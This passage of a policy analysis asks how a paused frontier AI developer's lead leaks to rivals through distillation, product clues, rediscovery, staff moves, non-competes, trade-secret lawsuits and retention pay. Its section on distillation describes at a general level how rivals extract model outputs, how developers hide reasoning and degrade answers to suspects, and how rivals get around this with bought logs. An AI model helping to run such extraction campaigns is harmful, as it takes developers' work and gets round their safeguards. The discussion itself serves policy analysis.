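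Three American security agencies took a stronger view in September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. The agencies based this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the amount a company collected doesn't show how much its models improved as a result. Their list of models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which came out seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the list can't show that the original R1 depended on distillation.

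Others have tried to express the benefit in months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American advances. These figures rely largely on a calculation by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which past trends suggest should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation cancels about half of that. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a later IFP report (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), cites an American industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven months to the lead. Saif Khan, one of its authors, also told a journalist that the gap could almost double. The agreement between these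 estimates should carry less weight because several of them come from the same people and part of the calculation rests on the R1 experiments described above.

All of these estimates assume that the leader keeps releasing better models. If it pauses and releases nothing new, its followers will eventually have learned most of what they can from its last public model. Distillation could bring them close to that model, but they would need their own research to go further. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, gave a similar reason in July when he told staff that the company would not distil rivals' models. He said the technique could help ByteDance close the gap but hardly overtake the leaders, and acknowledged that the company was falling behind without it.

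### What restricting access would cost

A paused developer could end new distillation by taking its products off sale. But it would lose the income that pays for its staff and chips, and its customers might pay a follower instead. Most developers would probably prefer to restrict access only for suspicious users.

Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their restrictions in 2026. They now hide their models' full reasoning and look for patterns typical of distillation. Anthropic also charges for requests that its model refuses on suspicion of distillation. The company says its new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, and they might cost it 5–7% of its revenue, Hindustan Times reports. In OpenAI's tests, attackers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around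 the measures.

Hiding the reasoning protects a coding model less than a mathematics model. When a programmer uses Claude to fix software, the files Claude edits and the tests it runs are still visible, and a follower can train on that record. Chinese companies have also bought records of other people's conversations with American models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The leader can't easily detect this, because the original users were legitimate.

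Stricter controls also affect innocent customers. Toner warned that many of the available measures would flag legitimate activity and make the products harder to use. The security agencies recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers, so a wrongly suspected customer could get worse answers without knowing it.

There are early signs that the restrictions have had an effect. Late in 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap between Chinese and American models, then three to six months, might grow to as much as nine. But the United States had also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, so any change in the gap can't be put down to distillation alone.

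### Clues in a product

Even if a follower doesn't train on a product's answers, it can learn from the product, above all that the leader's approach works. Suppose a follower has ten methods to test, each of which takes a month. It thinks there is a 20% chance that one of them works, and it will give up if that chance drops below 10%. After six failures the chance is down to 9%, so it stops with four methods untested. A follower that has seen the leader succeed, and is sure that the leader's method is among the ten, would carry on, because after six failures each of the remaining four has a one in four chance of being right. This follower could also justify testing all ten at once, which would take more compute but only one month.

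How fast a model writes gives a clue to its size. For each token, the chips normally have to read all the active parameters from memory. Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips can together read about 27 trillion bytes a second. If a model running on them writes 100 tokens a second and stores each parameter in one byte, it can have at most about 270 billion active parameters. An outsider usually has to guess which chips the company uses and how it stores the parameters. Some developers also have a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check together, which makes the large model look smaller than it is.

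Prices are harder to interpret. If a company isn't selling at a loss, its price is an upper limit on what the model costs to run. A large price cut at the same quality may mean the company has found a more efficient method, or only that it wants more customers.

A model's behaviour can suggest how it was trained. If it takes longer to answer harder problems, it probably uses extra computation for reasoning. If it suddenly gets much better at operating a web browser, the developer has probably trained it on browser tasks. A follower can then build or buy similar tasks. According to ChinaTalk, suppliers sell new training tasks to leading laboratories at high prices and, some months later, to others for much less.

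### Independent discovery

Followers may also discover a method without any help from the leader. This happened with public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked it out in secret, and academics discovered it independently several years later.

| Discovery | At GCHQ | In public | Head start |
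|---|---|---|---|
| The general idea | James Ellis, 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| A working public-key cipher | Clifford Cocks, 1973 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| A way to agree on a secret key over an open line | Malcolm Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |

GCHQ kept its work almost perfectly secret until 1997, but it had exclusive knowledge for only two to six years. Knowing what to look for seems to have helped the academics. Rivest and his colleagues found their cipher within about a year of Diffie and Hellman's paper, while the same step took GCHQ more than three years, with only a few people aware of the problem.

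AI methods probably stay exclusive for less time than GCHQ's cryptography did. Few academics worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, whereas thousands of researchers are now trying to improve language models. Cottier's six-month estimate for GPT-3 is consistent with this. GCHQ learned from Diffie and Hellman's paper that it had lost its advantage, but a company that catches up in AI might publish nothing, so a paused leader could go on guarding a method that its rivals already used.

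The number of organisations that could rediscover a method also depends on how much compute the experiments need. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For about half of them, the experiments in the original papers could have been run on eight H100 chips. The transformer experiments ran on a single machine with eight older GPUs. A university department could afford that hardware, so compute was not the main obstacle to discovering many of these methods. Researchers still needed the idea, and many groups that had eight GPUs did not come up with the transformer.

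Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and most later tests on larger models. They also exclude methods that companies such as OpenAI kept secret, which may have needed more compute. The computing capacity behind new innovations has roughly doubled each year. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. A leading developer's closest followers could afford such a cluster, though most universities could not.

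### When AI systems do the research

If AI systems take over more of a laboratory's research, more of its know-how will be in files it can guard. Judgment about which experiment to try next would be partly in the model weights, and records of failed attempts would be in the logs. An employee who supervised hundreds of AI agents might leave with a general idea of what they had found but few of the details. Securing weights and logs would then protect more of the laboratory's lead than it does today. But because they would hold more of the know-how, they would also be more attractive to thieves, and Fist and colleagues warn that AI companies can't currently stop the most capable attackers from stealing weights.

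Some evidence suggests that research is moving in this direction. In an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, the company's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time. Its models also outperform people on a task that involves speeding up AI training when both have the same fixed time. These results show that AI systems can do some of a researcher's work, but they don't show that departing staff now know less about their employer's methods.

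Followers can use AI models for research too, and some of the best are sold commercially. In May, Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories of using American models as tools in their own AI research. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its internal software development. A leader that paused but kept selling its best coding model would therefore give its followers help with research as well as training data.

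Faster research by followers would make secrecy less useful. In the earlier model, perfect secrecy delays the self-reliant follower by about six weeks. If AI researchers doubled that follower's own pace and nothing else changed, it would catch up after 3.9 months instead of 7.1. Perfect secrecy would then delay it by only 12 days.

However, automated AI researchers need compute, both to run and to test their ideas. Epoch AI expects that companies with more compute will be able to run more of the best ones, which could widen their lead even if the compute gap stays the same. It described the gains so far as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". A leader that paused its automated research would give up much of this advantage, while followers with large clusters could continue theirs.

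It is not yet clear whether automation is speeding up AI progress. Anthropic's tests suggest that its 2026 Mythos models started a steeper trend, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August, according to IFP. For now, there is much stronger evidence that AI systems can do research tasks than that they help followers rediscover a leader's methods sooner.

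## What non-competes, garden leave and trade-secret law can hold back

A developer has two main legal tools to stop know-how from leaving with its staff. A non-compete agreement bars an employee from working for a rival for some time after leaving. Trade-secret law lets the employee join the rival but forbids them to disclose or use certain information there. Non-competes can keep a researcher's skill away from rivals altogether, but most of the leading American developers are in California, where courts won't enforce them. Trade-secret law applies in California, but it leaves out much of what makes an experienced researcher valuable.

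### Secrets and skill

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because it isn't publicly known and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect (Anadolu Agency, *Could Apple’s lawsuit become OpenAI’s biggest legal threat?*). Code, model architectures, training data and optimisation methods can all qualify, according to Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk in *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*. The owner can sue anyone who acquires the information by improper means, or who discloses or uses it without permission. The owner can't sue a competitor for discovering the same method independently or working it out from a product on sale.

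Employees may keep their general skill and experience. In *Herbert Morris v Saxelby* (1916), Britain's highest court refused to enforce a seven-year restriction on an engineer because it would have stopped him using skill he had acquired at work. A California appeal court reached a similar conclusion in *Hooked Media v. Apple* (2020). Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* (2026) quotes the court's reasoning that punishing a former employee for using their own knowledge would amount to "retroactively imposing on the employee a covenant not to compete".

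Trade-secret law protects only some of what an AI researcher knows. An unpublished set of training settings can be a trade secret, even if the researcher has it only in memory. A list of failed experiments can be one too, because it would save a rival money. But a researcher who joins the rival can use that list just by not suggesting those experiments, which leaves little evidence for a court to examine.

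The skill of rescuing a faulty training run or judging which small experiments will work at scale usually belongs to the researcher. It builds up over many projects and several employers, so no single company can easily claim it. Courts also increasingly require a company to identify its secret precisely enough for the defendant to respond, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. A company can hardly do that for tacit knowledge like this.

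### California and Britain

California law voids non-competes for employees. In 2024 the state let employees sue over such clauses, extended the ban to agreements signed outside California, and required employers to tell staff that existing clauses were void.

California's courts also reject the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which holds that someone in a sufficiently similar new job can't avoid using the former employer's secrets. Some other American courts accept it. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeal court upheld an order that kept a manager out of his new job at Quaker for about five months, although he had not signed a non-compete. *XAI V. OpenAI* (Tishler, 2026) explains that California's courts refused to adopt the doctrine in 2002 because it would in effect restore non-competes. A Californian judge would therefore be unlikely to bar a researcher from joining a rival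 on the grounds that Taiwan's courts used against Liang Mong-song.

British courts enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect the employer's legitimate interests. Employers can also put staff on garden leave, which keeps them on the payroll but bars them from working for anyone else. Google DeepMind reportedly uses both. According to TechSpot, former employees told Business Insider that people working on projects such as Gemini often face six-month restrictions and some senior researchers face a year. Some of them receive full pay during that time. heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year* reports that Google called its terms standard market practice.

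But Google develops Gemini in both London and California. A follower that can't hire a researcher in London for a year may within weeks be able to hire a colleague in California who knows much the same things.

Neither country has settled on a national reform. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, adopted a rule in 2024 banning nearly all non-competes. A federal court in Texas struck it down before it took effect, and the FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025. US rules therefore still depend largely on the state. In 2025 Florida, unlike California, allowed restrictions of up to four years for some highly paid staff.

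In 2023 the British government proposed limiting non-competes to three months, but it never legislated. The next government published a working paper in November 2025 and consulted until February 2026 on several options, including a time limit, a complete ban and a ban only for workers below a certain salary. The 2023 proposal would not have restricted garden leave, so a developer could still have kept researchers away from rivals by writing longer notice periods into their contracts and paying them throughout.

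### How much non-competes slow movement

The best-known evidence on non-competes comes from Michigan, which had banned them since 1905. In 1985 the state passed an antitrust law that repealed the ban, apparently without legislators noticing. The repeal let employers enforce non-competes, and it was unrelated to how often inventors were changing jobs.

In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Marx, Strumsky and Fleming used patents to follow inventors before and after the change. They counted a move when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different company. They compared the trend in moves in Michigan with the trend over the same years in states that still did not enforce non-competes, so that nationwide shifts would not distort the result. They also allowed for changes in the car industry, which dominated Michigan's economy.

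Inventors in Michigan became 8.1% less likely to change employer, relative to those in the other states, so about 92 of every 100 who would otherwise have moved still did. The effect was probably larger for people who had signed a non-compete, because the average includes inventors who had not. It was also stronger among inventors with skills specific to their firm and those who specialised in a narrow technical field. Many researchers at leading AI laboratories are also narrow specialists, so they might respond more than the average inventor did. But the study covers only people who patented both before and after a move, and few of them worked in a field where rivals compete as hard for a small group of people as AI laboratories do.

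Marx, Singh and Fleming studied Michigan again in *Regional Disadvantage?* (2015) and found that the change also made inventors more likely to move to states that did not enforce non-competes. The effect was strongest among those whose patents other inventors cited most. Some of the people a paused developer most wants to keep from its followers might therefore be the most likely to leave the jurisdiction.

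### xAI v. OpenAI

In California, a developer that loses researchers has to rely on trade-secret law. Elon Musk's xAI tried this after eight employees left for OpenAI in the summer of 2025. It alleged that two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had copied source code and other confidential material.

Li had accepted OpenAI's offer by 1 August. On 2 September, a court issued a temporary order barring him from any role at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that he no longer held its confidential information. OpenAI withdrew the offer. Li denies wrongdoing, and xAI's case against him continued separately.

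Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI, which xAI filed later in September, in February 2026 because xAI had described what its employees did before joining OpenAI but nothing that OpenAI itself had done. According to Tishler, the order against Li had also weakened xAI's position, because he never started work and there was therefore no basis for inferring that OpenAI had used whatever he took. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Lin refused xAI's request for six months to look for evidence, saying that the company should have investigated before suing.

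xAI's amended complaint focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, alleging that he had disclosed the reinforcement learning and post-training techniques behind Grok 4. Lin dismissed this version on 15 June without leave to amend again. She wrote that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, and that treating such questions as a sign of theft would expose any employer that asks them to lawsuits, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). She also held that passively receiving a secret isn't enough to make a company liable for acquiring it.

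That second point matters for a paused leader because a follower can interview the leader's researchers and ask what they have worked on. A candidate who says too much may be liable, but the follower is unlikely to be unless it sought the secret or later used it. The ruling could still be overturned, since xAI has appealed, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). OpenAI has asked the court to make xAI pay about $1.04 million of OpenAI's legal fees, arguing that xAI brought the claim in bad faith. An award might discourage other companies from suing on weak evidence.

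The suit took nearly nine months to reach that dismissal. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, so even if the company had won in June 2026, the techniques would already have been in use for at least 11 months. Rivals took four months to match o1 without any known help from a former employee.

If xAI had got further, it would have had to prove that OpenAI used its methods. Courts can infer this when a rival develops a product suspiciously fast. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a self-driving car company persuaded a judge that a start-up founded by its former chief executive could not have developed its driving software independently, because the start-up demonstrated the software ten weeks after another employee left WeRide. The start-up had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place. The argument from speed is weaker in AI, because the whole field advances quickly and rivals often reproduce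 new methods within months. Outsiders can also find few clues in a model about where a training technique came from.

### Apple v. OpenAI

Apple's lawsuit, filed on 10 July 2026, has gone better for the former employer so far, though it concerns consumer devices, not AI models. Apple alleges that Chang Liu, an engineer who joined OpenAI in January, kept an Apple laptop and used a flaw in the login system to download dozens of confidential files. It also says OpenAI's hardware chief, Tang Tan, asked candidates to bring "actual parts" from Apple to their interviews. OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

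According to Mondaq, Apple's claims against OpenAI include what xAI's lacked. Apple alleges that OpenAI asked for identifiable secrets, knew they were confidential and had a supplier use one of Apple's metal-finishing techniques. Apple does not argue that hiring its staff was itself unlawful.

On 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction. OpenAI then agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues, and to have forensic copies made of 14 employees' devices, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. The judge can enforce the agreement, but he has not ruled on whether OpenAI stole anything. In late November, OpenAI filed counterclaims accusing Apple of taking its secrets too. It also challenges Apple's employment contracts, arguing that they define confidential information so broadly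 that they restrict former employees' use of ordinary professional skills, according to Larson's *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions*.

Apple obtained some protection about three months after suing, and eight months after it first complained to OpenAI. That may be soon enough for a device that takes years to develop, but a paused AI developer with a six-month lead could lose half of it in three months. Its case would also often be weaker, because a researcher who explains a training method from memory leaves no downloaded files or missing parts as evidence.

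### A year of garden leave against a six-month lead

Garden leave avoids these problems of proof, because the employer only has to show where the researcher is working. Suppose a developer with a six-month lead pauses, and one of its researchers resigns that day to join a follower. The table shows how much of the lead is left when the researcher starts the new job, using the earlier model of a paused lead with the leak rate unchanged.

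| Length of garden leave | Lead left over a self-reliant follower | Lead left over a dependent follower |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 3.2 months | 3.5 months |
| 6 months | 0.8 months | 1.9 months |
| 12 months | None | Almost none |

After a year's leave, the researcher arrives too late to help either follower catch up, though they may still help the one they join move further ahead. The first six months of leave provide most of the benefit, because little of the lead remains to protect after that. The second six months help more if the developer has also stopped other leaks, because its lead over a follower that depends on those leaks would then last longer.

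Researchers who resigned before the pause will join followers during it. Someone who resigned 11 months before the pause and had to wait a year would start work a month into it. By then the follower has probably passed the point the leader had reached when the researcher resigned, so the researcher would be useful mainly for their judgment about experiments.

Garden leave does not stop followers from learning from papers and products or doing their own research. If half of what followers learned from the leader came through hiring, and garden leave stopped all of that half, the leak rate would halve. In the model, this gains about three weeks against the self-reliant follower and 4.4 months against the dependent one. The half is a guess, and garden leave would not stop all leakage through hiring, because a researcher on leave can still talk to friends.

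### What the restrictions cost

A year is a long time for a researcher to go without working in a field that changes every few months. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* quotes one former DeepMind employee asking, "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" Full pay replaces the lost salary but not the missed work, and some restrictions may come without pay.

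Non-competes also lower workers' pay while they are employed, because employers have less need to match outside offers. Balasubramanian and colleagues found in *Locked In?* (2022) that after Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015, job changes rose by 11% and pay for new hires by 4%. Non-competes also weaken competition. Samila and Sorenson found in *Noncompete Covenants* (2011) that extra venture capital led to more new companies and more patents in American states that restricted non-competes than in states that enforced them.

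A paused developer might welcome non-competes and garden leave because they slow competitors, but they would also keep its safety researchers from working elsewhere. A follower that keeps training more capable models during the pause may badly need people who know how to test them. The paused developer could exempt safety staff from garden leave, but many of them also know how its models are trained.

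Developers that pause together might prefer to promise not to hire one another's staff, which would work even in California but would be legally dangerous. In 2010 the US Justice Department took action against Apple, Google and four other companies for agreeing not to approach one another's employees. In 2015 Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe settled a related lawsuit by their workers for $415 million.

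## Retention pay and deferred equity

A developer in California can't bar its researchers from joining a rival, but it can make leaving expensive, mainly through deferred equity, which is shares that employees receive only if they stay for a set time. The more the shares are worth, the more an employee gives up by leaving. A pause may lower the shares' value, which would weaken the incentive to stay when the developer most wants to keep its staff.

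### How deferred pay works

Employees earn their shares gradually, through vesting. Technology companies commonly spread vesting over four years, with no shares vesting until the end of the first year, a rule called the one-year cliff. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* gives the example of a 20,000-share award. An employee who leaves after 11 months gets none of it. After 12 months the employee owns 5,000 shares, and the rest vest over the next three years. Employees generally keep their vested shares when they leave, so only the unvested ones give them a reason to stay.

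Some companies also pay retention bonuses in cash or shares. A bonus encourages its recipient to stay only if the company defers it or can demand it back, because otherwise the recipient can take it and leave.

Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so companies arrange tender offers, in which they or their investors buy employees' shares at a fixed price. In October 2025 investors bought $6.6 billion of shares from current and former OpenAI employees who had held them for at least two years, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI vinde acțiuni de 6,6 miliarde de dolari pentru a-și motiva angajații*. Anthropic's buyback earlier that year required two years' service and capped sales at 20% of a person's shares or $2 million, as The Decoder reported in *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. These conditions give newer employees a reason to wait. But both offers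 were open to former staff, so those who already qualified could join a rival and still sell.

After a company lists on a stock exchange, a lock-up limits how soon existing shareholders can sell. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares that day and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must schedule each sale at least 30 days ahead, and many must wait 60 days.

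Anthropic's lock-up also covers former employees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, so a lock-up doesn't directly keep anyone in their job. But it leaves departing researchers with a large stake in the company, and their shares would probably fall if they helped a follower overtake it. Scheduled sales could also make a pause easier to plan, because executives can discuss it with researchers who can't sell quickly on the news.

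### What it would cost to match a rival's offer

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher has $8 million of shares that will vest over the next two years. The developer pauses, and the expected value of those shares falls by a quarter, to $6 million. A rival offers $9 million over the same period. To match it, the developer must add $3 million. If 200 researchers are in the same position, matching the offers would cost $600 million.

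The pause accounts for only $400 million of that, because the rival's offer was already $1 million better for each researcher. If the researchers had been turning down the extra million because they liked their work, and they still like it during the pause, $2 million each will keep them. If the pause has taken away the part they liked, even $3 million may be too little.

A joint pause would be much cheaper. If the rival pauses too and its offer is all in shares that also lose a quarter of their value, that offer is worth only $6.75 million. The gap is then $750,000 a person, or $150 million in total, which is less than before anyone paused.

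The leading companies could afford the larger sum, $600 million over two years. That is $75 million a quarter, about 3% of OpenAI's stock pay in the third quarter of 2026, which came to $2.6 billion according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A start-up with a few good researchers and no large reserves would struggle to pay that much.

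Whether the money is well spent depends on the follower. If the payments stopped all leaks through hiring, they would gain the developer weeks against a self-reliant follower and months against a dependent one, the same as garden leave in the earlier example.

### How far a pause might lower the value of shares

The 25% fall is an assumption, but AI companies' revenue depends heavily on new models. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as necessary to stay competitive. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of the company's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old. After six months without a release, Anthropic would have no models that new. Many customers would presumably keep using the older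 ones for a while, but those who wanted something better could switch to a follower.

Investors kept funding OpenAI after its short pauses. In November 2026 it raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 47% more than in March, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). It had first sought about $1.4 trillion. The pauses may have contributed to the shortfall, but investors had also become more worried about the cost of data centres across the industry. Anthropic had taken no long pause, yet its expected valuation fell by about a quarter, from $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion, between mid-August and the publication of its prospectus, as its growth slowed.

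A developer can also make its shares less attractive by delaying its stock market listing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would not list in 2026 because work on AI safety had to advance first, according to Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var*. Its staff therefore still depend on occasional tender offers to sell their shares. *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés* (Rahmoune, 2026) describes one in August worth $7 billion.

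### Competition for researchers in 2025 and 2026

Meta pushed up pay for experienced researchers in the summer of 2025 by offering some of them hundreds of millions of dollars, and in rare cases as much as $1 billion, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Jacobs in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*. Meta has disputed some press accounts of individual offers, so the highest figures are uncertain. More than 20 OpenAI employees accepted Meta's offers. OpenAI responded in August with one-off bonuses, some worth millions. Its stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee across roughly 4,000 staff, 34 times the average at 18 other technology companies shortly before they went public.

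OpenAI also gave up one of its means of holding new staff, the vesting cliff, which is the period employees must work before they receive any shares. It shortened the cliff from 12 months to six in April 2025 and abolished it in December, and xAI made a similar change, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). OpenAI wanted new employees to take risks without fearing that they would lose their jobs before receiving shares, Nusca reports in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025). The change makes it easier for new staff to leave, but also easier to recruit people from other companies. If companies trailing a paused developer drop their cliffs, its researchers can join them without the risk of working for up to a year and receiving no shares.

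Thinking Machines' experience suggests that a vesting cliff can delay departures without preventing them. Realtid's *Hoppade av OpenAI för att starta rival* reports that 13 of the company's original 42 staff had left a little over a year after it started, several of them around the time they passed the cliff. Meta hired seven people from the company. The timing is consistent with staff waiting for their first shares to vest, though Meta's offers might have drawn them away anyway. A young company that hired most of its team at once could lose many of them together if a pause began soon after their first shares vested.

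Planned listings have attracted researchers to OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that current and former Google DeepMind employees cited the chance to own shares before a listing as one reason for recent departures. But a listing also makes many employees rich enough to leave. Hill.com, a marketplace for private companies' shares, estimated that after Anthropic listed, about 5,100 of its 5,300 staff had holdings worth more than $1 million, and up to 600 had more than $100 million (HotNews.ro, *Ziua în care aproape toți cei 5.300 de angajați de la Anthropic*).

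Anthropic's employees expect their shares to rise further and so rarely leave, Hill.com's chief executive said, according to Vedomosti (2026), citing CNN. A pause would threaten that expectation. Not everyone stayed for the stock market listing, however. Shortly before it, Claude Code lost three leading staff members in two weeks, TMTPost reports in *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮*.

### How many employees stay

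The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used a database of more than 650 million professionals to count how many of the people each company hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. The results appear in TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The last column of the table converts them into expected losses over a six-month pause, assuming that people leave at a constant rate and that the pause doesn't change that rate.

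| Company | Still there after two years | Expected loss in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 5% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 10% |
| Meta | 64% | 11% |

At these rates, a group of 200 key researchers would lose between 11 and 21 people in six months even if nobody objected to the pause. Not all of them would join followers. The rates are for employees in general who were hired before the bidding of 2025.

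Nolan reports more recent figures from Zeki Data, a British company, which show that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki used public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies, and excluded managers.

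Ratios of hires to departures reflect growth as well as loyalty. If two companies each start the year with 1,000 researchers and lose 100, one that doubles in size has a ratio of 11 and one that stays the same size has a ratio of 1. If a paused developer stopped hiring, its ratio would collapse even if departures didn't rise. The ratio also depends heavily on whom the analyst counts, since SignalFire put Anthropic's ratio for engineers at only 2.68 in 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war*.

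### Reasons other than money

DeepMind's recent loss of researchers shows that a rich company with plenty of chips can still struggle to keep them. Its staff told Nolan about low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. Many had joined to do open-ended science and then had to work on products. Zeki's researchers think that tighter publication rules also made DeepMind less attractive. A paused developer could easily have several of these problems at once, since it would be losing ground to competitors and would have reason to restrict publication.

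Researchers also want freedom to pursue their preferred technical approach, according to Axios, and some care about status. A computer scientist quoted by Mint suggested that people want to work for whichever company has the most admired model at the time. If that is right, a leading company would lose some of its appeal once a follower released a better model.

Some researchers told Axios that they expect AI systems to take over much of their work, which would end their bargaining power. They may prefer money now to shares that vest in three years. A long pause could also use up some of the last years in which their skills are highly paid, although a pause across the whole field might extend those years.

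Employees' belief in a developer's mission can help the developer keep them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to match Meta's offers in 2025 and said that some of his employees had turned Meta down anyway. He argued that Meta was trying to buy "alignment with the mission", which he said could not be bought. He had an interest in saying so, but SignalFire's figures put Anthropic's retention slightly ahead of DeepMind's and well ahead of Meta's.

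### Would a pause drive researchers out?

The assumption that a slowdown would drive researchers to leave depends on their wanting to build more capable models as quickly as possible. Many say they don't, including the more than 1,200 who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced he was leaving because he did not want to contribute to a race with OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as quoted by Axios. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI systems with human intentions, publicly supported his warning but stayed at the company. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) quotes an OpenAI investor who thinks AI companies must put safety first to keep their best researchers.

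A pause could be a reason for people like these to stay, but the petition is weak evidence of how most researchers would behave. Someone could sign a call for a slowdown across the field and still dislike working for the only company that had stopped. Signing is also much easier than giving up interesting work. Even if all the signatories had worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, they would have made up only about one in eight of the two companies' staff, based on OpenAI's headcount from late 2025, and many worked elsewhere.

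Leakage also depends on which researchers leave. Someone who resigns because a company is moving too fast probably won't join a follower that is still racing, but someone who resigns because training has stopped may want the job a follower is offering. A pause could therefore reduce total departures and still send more know-how to followers.

### Rewarding the wrong people and trapping critics

Retention pay tends to go to people with outside offers, who are not always the ones whose knowledge most needs protecting. Amodei objected similarly to matching Meta's offers, saying it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached. A paused developer could instead decide whose departure would help a follower most and pay those people before they receive an offer, though it would still have to explain the difference in pay to other staff.

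High pay may also attract people who would resent a pause. Anthropic reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). One candidate admitted they would not be happy. The question may discourage some applicants who care mainly about money, but others can guess which answer the company wants.

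Employees with large shareholdings have a financial reason to oppose a pause. In the worked example, a pause costs each researcher $2 million before any compensation. But so far, many well-paid researchers have used their influence in favour of caution. OpenAI staff told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. A developer could reduce the conflict of interest by paying retention awards as fixed cash sums on set dates. The awards would not lose value if the share price fell, and staff would gain nothing from an early return to training.

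The more serious objection is that deferred pay can keep critics quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI then removed the provision and released most former employees from the promise. The threat was much harsher than ordinary vesting, under which employees who leave lose only the shares they have not yet earned.

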